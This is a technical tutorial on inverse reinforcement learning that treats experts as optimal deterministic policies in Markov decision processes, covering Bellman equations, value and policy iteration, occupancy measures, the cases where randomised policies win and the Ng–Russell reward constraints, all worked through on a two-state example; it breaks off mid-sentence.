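# Modelling expert behaviour as optimal deterministic policies in Markov decision processes

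## What it means to model an expert as optimal

Researchers who study how machines learn from behaviour call whoever they observe the "expert", whether that is a driver, a helicopter pilot, the head of maintenance at a bus company or an animal looking for food. To model the expert as optimal is to assume that the expert faces a planning problem, has solved it exactly, and in each situation takes the one action that the solution specifies. This assumption is useful for inferring what the expert wants, which an observer can't see directly and needs some rule to connect to the expert's actions. Describing the actions themselves doesn't require it. In machine learning, inferring wants from actions is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists have their own version, which has a longer history.

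### The planning problem

Suppose an expert starts in state A, which could be a town, a job or a feeding site. At each step in A, the expert can stay or move. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the expert in A. Moving gives no reward at that step but leads to state B, where the expert receives a reward of 1 at every later step, forever. The expert cares about the whole stream of rewards, but each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

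The expert should move, because moving at once yields 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while staying forever yields 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a planning problem with five parts. The states are the situations the expert can be in (A and B), and the actions are the expert's options (stay and move). The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the example these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but in most applications outcomes are partly random. The reward r(s, a) is what the expert receives for taking action a in state s. The variables x and y stand for the reward for staying in A and the reward in B, which need not be 0.5 and 1. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay; here it is 0.9. "Markov" means that the next state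 depends only on the present state and action, not on how the expert got there.

A policy, written π, is a rule for acting. A deterministic policy names one action per state; a stochastic policy gives probabilities instead, such as a coin toss between staying and moving. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted reward,

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation averages over the luck in the transitions and in the policy itself. An expert who tosses a fair coin at every step in A collects about 8.64 on average, which is less than 9. Randomising never beats the best deterministic policy in problems of this kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the textbook result that an optimal deterministic policy always exists when states and actions are finite in number. Finding one from a known reward is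 the forward problem, and the usual tools for it are the Bellman equations, which tie the worth of a state to the worth of the states that can follow it.

### From actions back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an unknown reward from known behaviour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway. The car is the learner, and the driver already in the lane is the expert, who brakes or accelerates according to an optimal policy for some MDP. The learner has to infer the driver's reward from recorded traffic. It usually doesn't have the policy itself, only trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions taken in them.

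Suppose a learner sees the expert in A move, and knows everything about the example except x and y. What the learner can infer about x and y depends on how the expert chooses. If the expert maximises discounted reward, moving (worth 9y) must be at least as good as staying (worth 10x), so x is at most 0.9y. If the expert considers only the next payment, the choice was between x and nothing, so x is at most zero and y could be anything. If the expert usually picks the better action but sometimes slips, the move only makes some values of x and y more likely than others. If the expert always picks the worse action, x is at least 0.9y.

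The learner has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns an expert's reward into a policy. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat an IRL problem as incomplete without one. The common choices they list include experts who are exactly optimal, nearly optimal, optimal within certain constraints, or noisy in one of two ways.

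Learning the rule from the same data as the reward is unlikely to work. Armstrong and Mindermann analysed this joint problem in 2018. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports their finding that a learner with a bias towards simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the reward wrong.

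A behavioural model does not make the answer unique either. If the expert is optimal, the observed move is consistent with every pair where x is at most 0.9y, including x = 0 and y = 0. Cao and colleagues observe that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

### The four parts of the optimality model

Under the optimality model, the expert takes only actions that maximise expected discounted reward. The deterministic form combines four assumptions, which are worth separating because a real expert can violate one and still satisfy the others.

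The expert has a fixed reward. The values of x and y and the discount factor stay the same across steps and demonstrations. A driver who wants speed in the morning and scenery in the afternoon violates this assumption, unless the modeller includes the time of day in the state. More fundamentally, a reward function may not be able to capture everything an expert wants. In separate work, Skalse and Abate give examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

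Modelling an expert as optimal also assumes that the expert knows the transition probabilities. An expert who wrongly believes that the road out of A leads nowhere will stay there, and a learner who assumes the expert's beliefs are correct will overestimate how much the expert likes A. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) relaxes this assumption. Its method applies to agents who know the basic structure of a task but not its parameters, and infers their beliefs from their actions. It was tested on simulated agents catching fireflies in virtual reality. In classical IRL, the learner also needs to know the transition probabilities to interpret the expert's choices.

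Most people would first doubt that the expert plans without error. Such planning requires summing two series in the two-state example, but in traffic it would require comparing every course of action over every way the other drivers might respond. Skalse and Abate call the optimality assumption "often unrealistic" because people make mistakes and have limited information and cognitive resources.

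The remaining assumption, one action per state, nearly follows from the other three. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single action generally attains the maximum, so an optimal policy is what game theorists call a pure strategy. When actions tie, however, determinism must be assumed separately. At x = 0.9 and y = 1, for example, staying and moving are both worth 9, so any mixture of them is optimal.

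Because the model is deterministic, with y = 1 the expert always moves at x = 0.89 and never at x = 0.91. The behaviour therefore shows which side of the threshold the reward is on, but not how far away it is. A single contrary observation also refutes the model. If an expert stays in A on Monday and moves on Tuesday, the model gives that behaviour probability zero, unless the two actions are tied. Such cases are common in real data. Economists handle them, as Rawat and Rust describe, by assuming that the decision maker sees something the observer does not, so that a deterministic choice looks random to the observer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) drops strict optimality for the same reason and uses a model in which better actions are only more probable.

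Definitions also differ on the states in which an expert's policy must be optimal. An expert that starts in B never has to choose an action in A, so it loses nothing if its policy assigns the wrong action there. Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one that takes only optimal actions in every state. Lazzati and Metelli require only that the policy be best from the starting state, so the expert's behaviour constrains the reward only through the states that the expert can reach. The difference is considerable when the demonstrations cover a small part of a large problem.

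Even so, the assumption that experts act optimally has lasted. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces IRL as assuming "optimal or near-optimal" behaviour under an unknown reward, then uses a stochastic model to account for variability.

### Where the idea came from

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied this problem in 1964, before it had its present name. He started from a control law, the engineer's term for a policy, and asked what costs it minimises. Cao and colleagues describe his question as whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal policies. Kalman already saw that the observed controls need not be the only optimal ones.

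Economists took up the question in the 1970s. Keeney and Raiffa worked in 1976 on static choices with immediate outcomes, and Sargent extended the approach in 1978 to firms whose demand for labour unfolds over time. What economists now call dynamic discrete choice took shape in the 1980s, and Aguirregabiria and Mira's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* traces it to four papers. In 1984, Wolpin studied how couples decide about having children when some of the children may die young, and Miller studied how workers choose their occupations. Pakes followed in 1986 with the decision to keep a patent in force, and Rust in 1987 with the decision to replace a worn machine. Rust studied a real expert, whom Decker's *Everything I Know About Dynamic Discrete Choice* identifies as Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance for a bus company in Madison with 162 buses that each ran about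 5,000 miles a month. Rust looked for the costs that would explain Zurcher's decisions about when to replace an engine.

Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. One intended use was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, for which nobody could simply write down the reward. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two of these need the whole policy, one for a finite table of states and one for a possibly infinite state space with a reward that is linear in chosen features. The third needs only a finite set of trajectories.

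### Copying the expert, or learning what the expert wants

Ng and Russell named two uses for IRL: learning skilled behaviour from a demonstrator, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The behavioural model has to meet quite different standards for each use.

A learner that only needs to imitate an expert can do so with an incorrect reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The best-known early application also aimed at imitation. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation,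 uses no reward. It fits a rule from states to actions, whether or not the actions were optimal.

The second purpose is more demanding. Suppose the road from A to B gets longer, so the journey takes seven unrewarded steps instead of one. For the expert, with x = 0.5 and y = 1, moving is now worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78, and staying is still worth 5, so the expert would stay. A learner who had copied the old policy would keep moving. So would a learner who had inferred x = 0 and y = 1, even though that reward explained the original behaviour perfectly.

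Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. The argument is sound for the expert's true reward, but the learner has only one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that, under each of the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless when the learner uses the reward in its original environment, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one.

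Economists mostly want to predict behaviour in new settings. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so patterns fitted to past behaviour are unreliable for predicting the effects of a reform. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data alone could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed the market under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. These predictions depend on the inferred preferences being roughly the real ones, which agreement with past purchases does not establish.

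Some applications are in between. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of Google Maps that is, to their knowledge, the largest published use of IRL. It fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The study aimed to recommend good routes, including for trips that no driver in the data had made. For that, it is enough for the reward to rank routes as travellers would, whatever their reasons.

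### The order of the work

A modeller who assumes that the expert is optimal starts with the forward problem of finding the optimal policy for a given reward, since judging whether a reward explains a policy requires knowing which policy it implies. In the example, this means working out what an optimal expert would do for any x and y. The modeller then takes the observed policy as given and derives the constraints it puts on the reward, here that x is at most 0.9y. Many rewards satisfy these constraints, including some useless ones, so the modeller needs a further criterion to choose among them and must use judgement to pick that criterion, because the data don't determine it.

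So far the modeller has treated the policy as known. Actual demonstrations cover some states many times and others not at all, so the modeller needs to ask how much can be inferred from a limited sample. The modeller should also fit other models of the expert (noisy, short-sighted, mistaken about the dynamics) to the same demonstrations and see whether the inferred reward changes much.

The next step is to test the inferred model, preferably in a setting not used for the inference, such as the longer road to B. An expert who still sets out for B when the journey takes seven steps is not an optimal planner with x = 0.5, y = 1 and γ = 0.9, however well those values fitted the original demonstrations.

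## Solving the forward problem: value functions and stagewise maximisation

Comparing two sums was enough to solve the forward problem in the two-state example. A problem with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion, so adding up the rewards of every one is impractical. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, avoids this by working out the value of each state and then choosing the actions one state at a time.

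### What a policy is worth

The value function of a policy π, V^π(s), is the expected discounted reward of an expert who starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an expert who takes action a first and follows π from then on. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, link the two through the Bellman consistency equations:

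V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

The expert who tosses a fair coin at every step in A stays or moves with equal probability, so the value of A, v, is the average of the two action values. State B is worth 10, so moving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying is worth 0.5 + 0.9v. Solving v = ½(0.5 + 0.9v) + ½ × 9 gives the earlier figure of about 8.64, with staying worth about 8.27. Each state has one such equation and all of them are linear, so evaluating a fixed policy only requires solving a system of linear equations.

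A star marks the optimal value functions. V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The action gap is the difference in Q* between the best action in a state and another action.

### A fixed number of decisions

Finding V* is easiest when the expert has a known number of decisions left. Suppose the expert in the example adds up the rewards without discounting. With one decision left, staying in A gives a reward of 0.5 and moving to B gives nothing, so the expert should stay. With two left, staying gives 0.5 now and leaves the expert in A with one decision, which is worth another 0.5. Moving gives nothing now but leaves the expert in B with one decision, which is worth 1, so the two actions tie. Continuing in this way gives the following values.

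| Decisions left | Stay in A | Move from A | Best action in A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | stay | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | either | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | move | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | move | 4 |

This procedure, called backward induction, starts at the last decision and moves towards the first. It computes each row of the table from only the row above it. It works because the rewards still to come depend only on the next state and the number of decisions left, so the expert can settle the later choices before considering the present one.

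The best action in A depends on the stage, even though the reward and the transitions never change, so a policy for this problem must specify an action for each combination of state and stage. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how to fit this into the usual framework by giving each stage its own copy of the states. "A with three decisions left" and "A with one decision left" then become different states, and a deterministic policy again specifies one action for each state.

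An observer who overlooks the deadline can easily misread such an expert. The expert leaves A at once in a demonstration with three decisions but stays in a demonstration with one. If the observer records both situations as "state A", the expert will seem inconsistent or seem to have changed preferences.

### No final decision

An infinite horizon has no last stage from which to work backwards. However, an expert who is in A today faces exactly the same future as an expert who is in A next year, so each state needs only one value. That value has to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

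V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is Q*(s, a). The equation differs from the consistency equations in one respect, which is that the maximum over actions replaces the policy's average. (Models of noisy experts change this step and use a smoothed maximum.)

With the discount factor back at 0.9, state B satisfies V*(B) = 1 + 0.9 V*(B), so V*(B) = 10. It follows that Q*(A, move) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If staying were the better action in A, the equation would read V*(A) = 0.5 + 0.9 V*(A) and give a value of 5, which is less than the 9 available from moving. Moving must therefore be optimal, V*(A) = 9, and

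Q*(A, stay) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6.

This is higher than the 5 that an expert would get by staying forever, because it is the value of staying once and then acting optimally, which here means moving. The action gap is 9 − 8.6 = 0.4, or γy − x in general, because an expert who delays the move by one step gains x and loses γy.

When staying is optimal, the formula for the gap changes to (x − γy)/(1 − γ). At x = 1.3, staying forever is worth 13 and moving is still worth 9, so the gap is 4. This is ten times the gap at x = 0.5, although both values of x are 0.4 from the threshold of 0.9. The difference arises because the expert can correct an unnecessary stay at the next step but cannot return from B. Action gaps therefore depend on how reversible a mistake is as well as on the rewards, and this will matter for any model in which mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

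### Why the equation has exactly one solution

In the example, we could guess which action attains the maximum and check the guess. For larger problems, we need a general argument that a solution exists and is unique.

Let T be the Bellman optimality operator, which substitutes any guess V of the state values into the right-hand side of the optimality equation and returns the result as a new guess. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most δ in every state. For a given action, the two expressions in brackets contain the same immediate reward, so they differ only in the discounted average of the next state's value, and by at most γδ. Since this bound holds for every action, it also holds for the maxima. Applying T therefore reduces the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times what it was.

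Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. It can't have two fixed points, because T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists and that applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess.

Distance in this argument means the largest difference between two guesses in any state. Rawat and Rust state the property for ordinary Euclidean distance, for which it can fail. For example, two guesses that both assign 0 to A but assign 10 and 11 to B are at distance 1 by either measure. After one application of T, they differ by 0.9 in both states, so the largest difference has shrunk, but the Euclidean distance has grown to about 1.27.

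### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration applies T repeatedly. Starting from zero for both states, the first pass gives 0.5 for A and 1 for B. On the second pass, staying in A is still better than moving, by 0.95 to 0.90, and the value of B rises to 1.9. On the third pass, moving becomes better, by 1.71 to 1.355. The three passes give the values of discounted problems with one, two and three decisions left, so value iteration amounts to backward induction over a horizon that grows by one decision with each pass.

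The values converge slowly. After n passes the error in B is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 66 passes to bring it within 0.01. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error by the same factor of a thousand takes 688 passes. The correct action appears much sooner, on the third pass, when both values are still about 7.3 too low. That pass uses the values from the second, whose errors were 8.05 in A and 8.1 in B. These errors nearly cancel when the expert compares the two actions, because shifting the value of every state by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rawat and Rust note.

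A modeller who doesn't know V* can't detect such a cancellation and needs a bound on the loss. Belomestny and colleagues report that if no state's value is off by more than ε, a policy that takes the action that looks best under those values loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9. A small change between passes doesn't show that ε is small. With the same γ, if every value is too high by 1, the next pass lowers each by only 0.1, so the modeller must divide the last change by 1 − γ to bound the remaining error.

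Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, works on policies directly. It evaluates the current policy exactly, switches each state to the action with the highest action value, and repeats. If the first policy is to stay in A, staying is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. B is worth 10, so moving is worth 9 and the policy switches to moving. A is now worth 9 and staying is worth 8.6, so no switch improves the policy, and the algorithm stops with the exact answer after evaluating two policies. It must stop in any finite problem, because each change improves the policy and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

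Both value iteration and policy iteration require a lot of computation in large problems. One pass of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Policy iteration usually needs few rounds, but evaluating a policy exactly takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. IRL multiplies this computation because, as Rawat and Rust explain, searching for a reward that fits the behaviour requires solving the forward problem repeatedly. If the state consists of six continuous quantities, a grid with 10 points for each has a million states. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid computation that grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities.

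### Why one action per state is enough

Both algorithms search only for deterministic policies. Justifying this requires a proof that no policy could do better by being stochastic or by using the whole history of states and actions. The proof in Grand-Clément has two parts.

The first part shows that a deterministic policy attains the solution V of the optimality equation. Let π be a deterministic policy that takes an action attaining the maximum in each state. Then V also satisfies the consistency equations for π. Their only solution is the value of π, so V^π = V.

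The second part shows that no policy does better. Suppose the expert follows an arbitrary policy for one decision in state s and then receives V(s′), where s′ is the next state, instead of what the policy would earn from there. The expected total is then an average of the bracketed expressions in the optimality equation, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. This average is at most V(s), because V(s) is the largest of those expressions. Repeating the argument for H decisions shows that the expected reward from those decisions, plus γᴴ times the value of the state reached at the end, is at most V(s). As H grows, the last term shrinks to zero and leaves the policy's true value, which is therefore also at most V(s).

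In the example, an expert who stays with probability q at the current step and behaves optimally afterwards has an expected return of 8.6q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 0.4q, so any positive q lowers the expected return.

The proof also establishes that the single policy π is optimal from every starting state, a property that Grand-Clément calls uniform optimality. This is the stricter of the two definitions of an optimal expert, and the one that Skalse and Abate use. A policy that meets only the looser definition may have a value function that does not satisfy the optimality equation.

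The result also holds beyond finite problems. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) rely on it for experts with continuous states and actions, such as physical control systems, in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*. They require the sets of states and actions to be closed and bounded, the costs to be continuous, and the transitions to vary continuously in a weak sense with the state and action.

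### The forward problem as a linear programme

The optimality equation contains a maximum and so isn't linear. However, a maximum is the smallest number that is at least as large as every item on a list, and this makes it possible to replace the equation with linear inequalities. For the running example, the linear programme is to minimise V(A) + V(B) subject to

V(A) ≥ 0.5 + 0.9 V(A)

V(A) ≥ 0.9 V(B)

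V(B) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(B).

The third inequality requires V(B) to be at least 10. The second then requires V(A) to be at least 9, which is stricter than the first inequality's bound of 5. The minimum is therefore at V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10, the optimal values. In general, there is one inequality for each state-action pair, and any V that satisfies them all is at least as large as V* in every state. At the solution, the inequality for moving holds with equality, while the one for staying has a slack of 0.4, which is the action gap. An observer who knows the expert's actions but not the reward can instead use these inequalities as constraints on r.

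The objective must give positive weight to every state. If only the starting state has weight, the programme can return values that are too high in other states, and a policy based on those values can be suboptimal. Grand-Clément constructs a five-state example in which such a policy achieves ¼ when the optimum is ½.

The variables in the dual of this linear programme describe how the expert spends time. They form the policy's occupancy measure, μ(s, a), which is the expected number of times that the expert takes action a in state s, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. The expected discounted reward is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. In the example, the entries of μ always add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Some other papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), multiply the entries by 1 − γ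 so that they add up to 1.

A list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure only if, for each state, the discounted visits equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the inflow from other visits. For an expert who starts in A, this leaves one free number, the discounted number of stays m, which can be anything from 0 to 10. The expert then makes 1 − 0.1m discounted moves and 9 − 0.9m discounted visits to B.

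| Policy in A | Stays | Moves | Visits to B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 8.64 |
| Toss one coin at the start, then always stay or always move | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The possible occupancy measures form a line segment with a deterministic policy at each end. The expected reward, 9 − 0.4m, falls steadily from one end to the other. With more states and actions, the segment becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) credits Derman's 1970 book with the result that its corners belong to the deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may reach it elsewhere too. This gives a second proof that some deterministic policy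 is optimal.

The corners are deterministic because each has at most as many positive entries as there are equations, and there is one equation per state. Every state that the expert visits must have at least one positive entry, so no visited state has a positive entry for a second action.

The same geometry explains why planning is tractable. Expected reward involves products of the policy's probabilities at different states and isn't concave in them, so hill climbing isn't guaranteed in general to find the maximum. But expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. Belomestny and colleagues call this the hidden convexity of the problem. A modeller can therefore solve the linear programme and then recover the policy. The probability of a in s is μ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. If that total is zero, the state is never visited and the policy can do anything there.

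### When actions tie

At the tie, where x = 0.9 and y = 1, the expected reward is 9 for every value of m, so every occupancy measure on the line segment is optimal. An expert could stay on even-numbered days and move on odd ones, or choose based on the history, without reducing the expected reward.

If two actions tie for best in each of ten states, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 uniformly optimal deterministic policies. Any policy that uses only maximising actions in every state is optimal, whatever probabilities it gives them, so the deterministic model must separately assume one action per state.

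Mixing policies is safe only if each is optimal from every state. Grand-Clément gives the example of an expert who turns left or right twice and reaches the prize only if both turns are in the same direction. "Always left" and "always right" both reach the prize from the start, but an expert who tosses a fair coin at each turn reaches it only half the time. Each deterministic policy chooses the wrong action at the junction it never visits, and an expert who mixes the two can reach that junction and take the wrong turn.

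Exact ties are rare when rewards are arbitrary real numbers but common in problems people write down, where many actions have the same round-number reward and different routes have the same length. This is why the undiscounted example had a tie with two decisions left.

### When the best policy has to randomise

The proof assumes that only expected reward matters to the expert, that the expert can see the state, and that the rewards and transitions don't respond to the expert's policy. If any of these assumptions fails, every deterministic policy of the usual kind may be worse than a stochastic one.

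A limit on expected cost is the simplest case. Suppose a delivery driver chooses once between a fast road, with a reward of 1 and a toll of 1, and a slow road, with no reward and no toll. The employer caps the expected toll at 0.5. A driver who takes the fast road with probability q earns q and pays q on average, so the best choice within the cap is q = 0.5. The only deterministic policy within the cap is to take the slow road, which earns zero.

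With such a cap, the best action in a state can also depend on where the expert might have started. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which going right from the left-hand state is rewarded but counts against a constraint, and starting on the right earns credit towards meeting it. If the expert is certain to start on the left, the optimal policy in the left-hand state is to stay. If the probability of starting there is ⅔, the optimal policy is to choose between staying and going right by a fair coin flip, and if it is ½ or less, the optimal policy is always to go right. Without the constraint, a single policy would be optimal for all starting points.

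Replacing the cap with a charge for tolls can make the coin flip optimal, but not uniquely so. At a price of 1 per unit of toll, both roads are worth zero, so taking the fast road every day is also optimal, even though it breaks the cap. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that a suitable price turns the constrained solution into one of several tied solutions. An observer who leaves out the cap would thus conclude that the driver is indifferent between the roads, and could not explain the even split.

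The number of caps limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise, because each cap adds one equation to the linear programme and so allows one more positive entry at a corner. In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz proved for a much wider class of problems that, with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. An expert with one budget and a thousand states therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. Requiring a deterministic policy makes planning harder. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that the best stochastic policy under expected-cost constraints can be computed efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

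All this depends on the cap applying to an average. If the driver must never pay more than 0.5 on any trip, choosing by coin flip breaks the rule half the time, so the driver must always take the slow road. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves a similar result for problems with uncertain transitions, where a deterministic policy is enough if the constraint must hold at every step.

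Experts may also have to randomise when they can't see the state and don't remember what they have done. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which two cells look identical to the agent, but it needs to go east in one and west in the other. Under a memoryless deterministic policy, the agent has to go the same way in both, so it loops forever and never reaches the reward. If it chooses between east and west at random, it eventually gets there.

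Another of their examples has two hidden states. The agent receives +1 for the action that matches the current state and −1 for the other. A match moves the system to a random state, and a mismatch leaves it unchanged. An agent that always takes the first action eventually reaches the second state and receives −1 on every step from then on. An agent that chooses at random averages zero per step. An agent that alternates between the two actions never fails twice in a row and averages ⅓ per step.

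Alternating is deterministic, but it requires remembering the last action. Randomising was the best option only for an agent without memory. If the agent can remember its observations and actions, the modeller can define the state as the agent's belief about where it is. The problem is then an MDP again, usually a much larger one, with a deterministic optimal policy. Modelling such an expert therefore requires knowing what the expert can see and remember.

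The third case is an opponent who adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. Playing each option with probability ⅓ guarantees an average payoff of zero. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the theorem applies again, because the opponent is part of the environment and some single reply is always best.

The opponent can also be the worst case in a set of possible transition probabilities. Grand-Clément studies a planner who wants a guarantee against this worst case. At every second step the planner chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The worst case determines which action is rewarded after the planner has committed to a policy, and the same action is then rewarded every time. A planner who always picks the same action is guaranteed nothing. Tossing a coin every time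 guarantees an expected return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9 and is the best policy that ignores the past. The planner can raise this guarantee to 4.29 by tossing a coin only for the first choice, then repeating that choice if it was rewarded or switching permanently if it wasn't.

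## Turning an observed policy into constraints on the reward

Suppose the modeller knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state, but not the reward. In the running example, the modeller knows that the expert moves out of state A, and state B offers no choice. The expert's actions attain the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation, so the equation reduces to a set of linear inequalities in the reward.

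### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ng and Russell derived these inequalities in 2000 for the case where the expert receives a reward R(s) at every step it spends in state s, whatever action it takes. They label the expert's action a₁ in every state, even if that action is braking in one state and turning left in another. They can do this without loss of generality because the names of actions are arbitrary.

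For each action a, the matrix P_a contains the transition probabilities, with p(s′ | s, a) in row s and column s′. R is the column of rewards and I is the identity matrix. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell prove that the expert's policy is optimal if and only if every other action a satisfies

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where the inequality has to hold in every row, and so for every state.

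Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the inverse matrix as the series I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …. The t-th power of P_a₁ contains the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, so the sum contains the expected discounted number of visits to each state under the expert's policy, with one row for each starting state. Multiplying the sum by R gives V^π, the value of the expert's policy. The condition then requires P_a₁V^π to be at least P_aV^π, which means that the expert's action must lead to a next state worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action.

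The proof, as Oh presents it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when its action maximises Q^π(s, a) in every state. Q^π(s, a) is R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action and γ only rescales the other term, so comparing actions means comparing the expected value of the next state. Checking single departures from the policy is enough, because if none of them improves on V^π, then V^π solves the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V*.

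If the reward in the running example depends only on the state, the expert receives x at every step in A, including the step on which it leaves, and y at every step in B. The matrices below have their columns in the order A, B.

| Matrix | Row for A | Row for B |
|---|---|---|
| P_move | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| P_stay | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| P_move − P_stay | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (I − 0.9 P_move)⁻¹ | (1, 9) | (0, 10) |

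An expert who starts in A makes one discounted visit to A and nine to B, so A is worth x + 9y and B is worth 10y. The row for A in P_move − P_stay subtracts the value of A from the value of B, which gives 10y − (x + 9y) ≥ 0, or y ≥ x. The row for B gives 0 ≥ 0, because the expert has no choice there.

A problem with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) such inequalities. The earlier problem, with 20 states, 4 actions and a trillion policies, has only 60. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone with its tip at the zero reward, so doubling a solution or adding two solutions gives another solution.

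Komanduru and Honorio use this geometry to sort problems into three kinds, according to whether the observed policy is strictly optimal for some reward, optimal only in a tie with other policies, or optimal for no reward except zero. The last kind can't occur, because a reward of 1 in every state satisfies every inequality with equality. But some policies are optimal only for constant rewards. One example is a commuter who travels back and forth between A and B for ever, although staying is possible in both. Leaving A is optimal only if B is worth at least as much as A, and leaving B is optimal only if the reverse is true, so the two values must be equal and so must the two rewards. The commuter may enjoy travelling, but a reward that depends only on the state can't represent that.

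### Rewards that depend on the action

When rewards depend on the action, r(s, a) no longer cancels. Let r_a be the column of rewards for taking action a in each state. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, give the formula for the action values in this case, and it leads to the condition

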